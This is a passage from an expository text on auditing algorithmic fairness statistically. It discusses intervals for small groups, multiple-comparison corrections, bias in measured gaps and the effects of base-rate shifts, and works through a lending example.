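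Repeated records make the formula's interval too narrow. One of Zhang and Chu's comparisons used 31 hospital visits by only 24 readmitted patients. Two visits by the same person provide less information than visits by two people, so an auditor should treat the patient as the unit when calculating the interval.

### Intervals for small groups

The simple standard-error formula is unreliable when a group is very small. If a lender accepts all five of a group's repayers, T is 1 and its estimated standard error is zero, even though five people are too few to establish the true rate. For the same data, the Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for individual rates, runs from .57 to 1.

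Another option is the bootstrap, which resamples people from the data with replacement and recalculates the rate thousands of times. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems controlled by outside vendors, used 5,000 resamples for each of 216 group rates. Its smallest group, people of unknown gender, had 42 members. In a group that size, a selection rate of .50 has a margin of error of about ±.15. The bootstrap intervals do not account for variation from retraining the model.

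Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, switch methods according to group size. They use the simple kind of interval if the group and the comparison group each have at least 30 people accepted and 30 refused. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method. They add one to each of these four counts, draw many sets of rates that are plausible given the counts, calculate the gap for each set, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

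They tested this on COMPAS and census data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group, a fixed limit of .10 would have flagged a violation in about half of the splits, whereas their test gave the same answer every time. For one large group, the gap was below .10, but there was enough data to show that it was not zero.

Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can detect a disadvantage, even if every member is refused. A result of "no significant gap" in a smaller group is therefore not evidence of fairness. The test also gives developers a reason to collect less data, because a smaller sample is more likely to pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures, also based on hypothesis tests, that reward collecting more data.

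Testing many groups creates the opposite risk, of finding gaps that don't exist. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 64%. Sutariya and Petersen apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. They also make fewer comparisons by testing each combined group once, against people who differ from it on every attribute. For example, they compare young women with older men instead of with every other group.

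### Why measured gaps are too high on average

If the true positive rate were really .80 in both P and R, the measured rates would still differ by chance. The signed gap would average zero over many samples, but the absolute gap would average more than zero because it can't be negative. With 500 and 100 repayers in the two groups, the standard error of the signed gap is .044, and the expected absolute gap is .80 times that, or about .035.

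Taking the largest gap among several groups makes this worse. If every group has a true rate of .80 and 100 repayers, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured rates is .045 for two groups, .09 for five, .12 for ten and .15 for twenty. The equalized odds difference inflates the measured gap further because it takes the larger of the true positive and false positive gaps.

Keeping the sign of the gap removes the bias when the pair of groups is chosen in advance. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses signed gaps to show which group is favoured, rather than to remove bias. It then takes the maximum over all pairs, so a simple estimate from a sample would still have some upward bias.

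*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising gaps across groups, including the largest rate minus the smallest. In simulations of 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six overestimated the gaps. The bias grew with the number of groups, so a model could appear less fair by language than by age only because there were more languages than age groups.

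They propose a correction for one of the six measures, the variance of the rates across groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so an auditor can subtract the second part:

**corrected variance = measured variance − average squared standard error.**

For the true positive rates of P, Q and R, this is .0233 − .0011 = .0223. The square root, a typical distance between a group's rate and the average, falls only from .153 to .149 because the lender's gaps are large compared with their standard errors. The correction matters most when the true gaps are small or some groups have few members.

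An ordinary bootstrap does not solve the problem, because resampling adds random variation to that already in the data. In simulations with 100 groups of equal size and unequal true rates, 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value only 15% of the time. Correcting the variance once, by subtracting the squared standard errors, raised this to 68%. A "double-corrected" version, which subtracts roughly twice as much, reached 95%.

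Lum and colleagues then applied both versions to a model trained on census income data. Under the uncorrected intervals, true positive rates appeared to differ by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

This correction does not apply directly to the largest gap, which most auditors report, but auditors can simulate how large that gap would be by chance. If P, Q and R all had the pooled true positive rate of .80, the largest measured gap would average about .05, compared with the lender's gap of .30.

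An auditor can combine these methods as follows:

1. Choose the groups, the cutoff and the largest acceptable gap before looking at the results.
2. Publish the counts behind every rate.
3. Calculate an interval for each gap, using a small-sample method where any group has fewer than 30 relevant acceptances or refusals, and correct for the number of comparisons.
4. If reporting the largest of several gaps, simulate the decisions many times with the same rate in every group, and compare the measured gap with the results.
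5. Conclude that the gap is too large only if the whole interval is above the limit, and acceptable only if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, collect more data.

The lender's gap in true positive rates between P and R exceeds a limit of .05 even at the lower end of its interval.

### When base rates change

Suppose next year half of R's applicants, rather than a quarter, would repay, while the lender's true and false positive rates stay the same. R's selection rate becomes .50 × .60 + .50 × .10 = .35. The demographic parity difference from P falls from .275 to .15, although the lender has changed nothing. The equalized odds difference stays at .20.

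Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result. They assume that the share of people with each outcome may change within each group, but that the distribution of features among people with a given outcome in that group stays the same. A fixed rule then accepts the same share of people with that outcome as before, so T, F and the equalized odds difference cannot change. Each group's selection rate is F + b(T − F), so it changes linearly with the group's base rate, b.

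They also show that demographic parity rarely holds after such a change. T − F is .60 in P and .50 in R. If the lender satisfied parity with these rates and P's base rate then fell by .10, P's selection rate would fall by .06, and R's base rate would have to fall by exactly .12 to keep parity. Apart from such matching changes, parity continues to hold only if T equals F in both groups. One remark in the paper suggests that parity also holds if both base rates change by the same proportion, but this contradicts the theorem.

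In experiments on synthetic data, the researchers varied the two groups' base rates between .1 and .7. The equalized odds gap, which they define as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, stayed near .03, while the parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than .2. These results confirm the algebra, but they do not show how often real populations behave this way, because the researchers generated the data to satisfy their assumption. They also made census data satisfy it by resampling people within each sex and income class.

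Their correction restores demographic parity without new outcome labels. It first estimates each group's new base rate, for example by solving the selection rate equation for b, which gives (.35 − .10)/(.60 − .10) = .50 for R. It then updates each person's probability by multiplying their odds by the ratio of the group's new odds to its old odds. R's odds of repaying have risen from 1:3 to 1:1, so the factor is 3, and an applicant's 40% chance of repaying becomes 67%. Finally, it sets a separate cutoff for each group so that all groups have the same selection rate.

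| Synthetic data | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | .827 | .106 | .029 |
| New cutoffs only | .810 | .023 | .149 |
| Full correction | .810 | .020 | .152 |

The new cutoffs produced nearly all of the improvement in the parity gap. Updating the probabilities contributed little, but it lets the lender estimate its accuracy before anyone repays or defaults. The correction also increased the equalized odds gap fivefold, and it uses group membership at the time of the decision, which carries the legal risks described earlier.

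On the census data, the correction reduced the parity gap from .189 to .013 in one test, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In another test, the base rates were .20 and .25, and the original model had a parity gap of .149. The .05 difference in base rates can explain at most .05 of that gap, so most of it came from unequal error rates.

### When the error rates change too

It is plausible to assume that error rates stay stable when an outcome becomes more common but otherwise looks the same. If a disease spreads in one group and the new patients have the same symptoms as earlier ones, a test should detect the same share of cases. The assumption fails if the new cases are milder.

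It also fails if people's outcomes change while their recorded features do not. Suppose a debt relief programme enables 100 of R's 300 non-repayers to repay, but the lender's score does not account for the programme. R's base rate rises to .50, as before. But the lender accepts only 10% of the new repayers, because they still look like the people who used to default. R's true positive rate falls to (60 + 10)/200 = .35, and the equalized odds difference rises from .20 to .45. The demographic parity difference stays at .275 because the lender's decisions have not changed.

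So the same rise in R's base rate can change either measure without changing the other, depending on what caused the rise. The lender could not detect the debt relief case from its scores, because they have not changed. The equation for the new base rate would still give (.225 − .10)/(.60 − .10) = .25, when the true figure is .50. To detect the change, the lender would have to collect recent outcomes for some applicants in each group, including some it would normally refuse, and recalculate the true and false positive rates.
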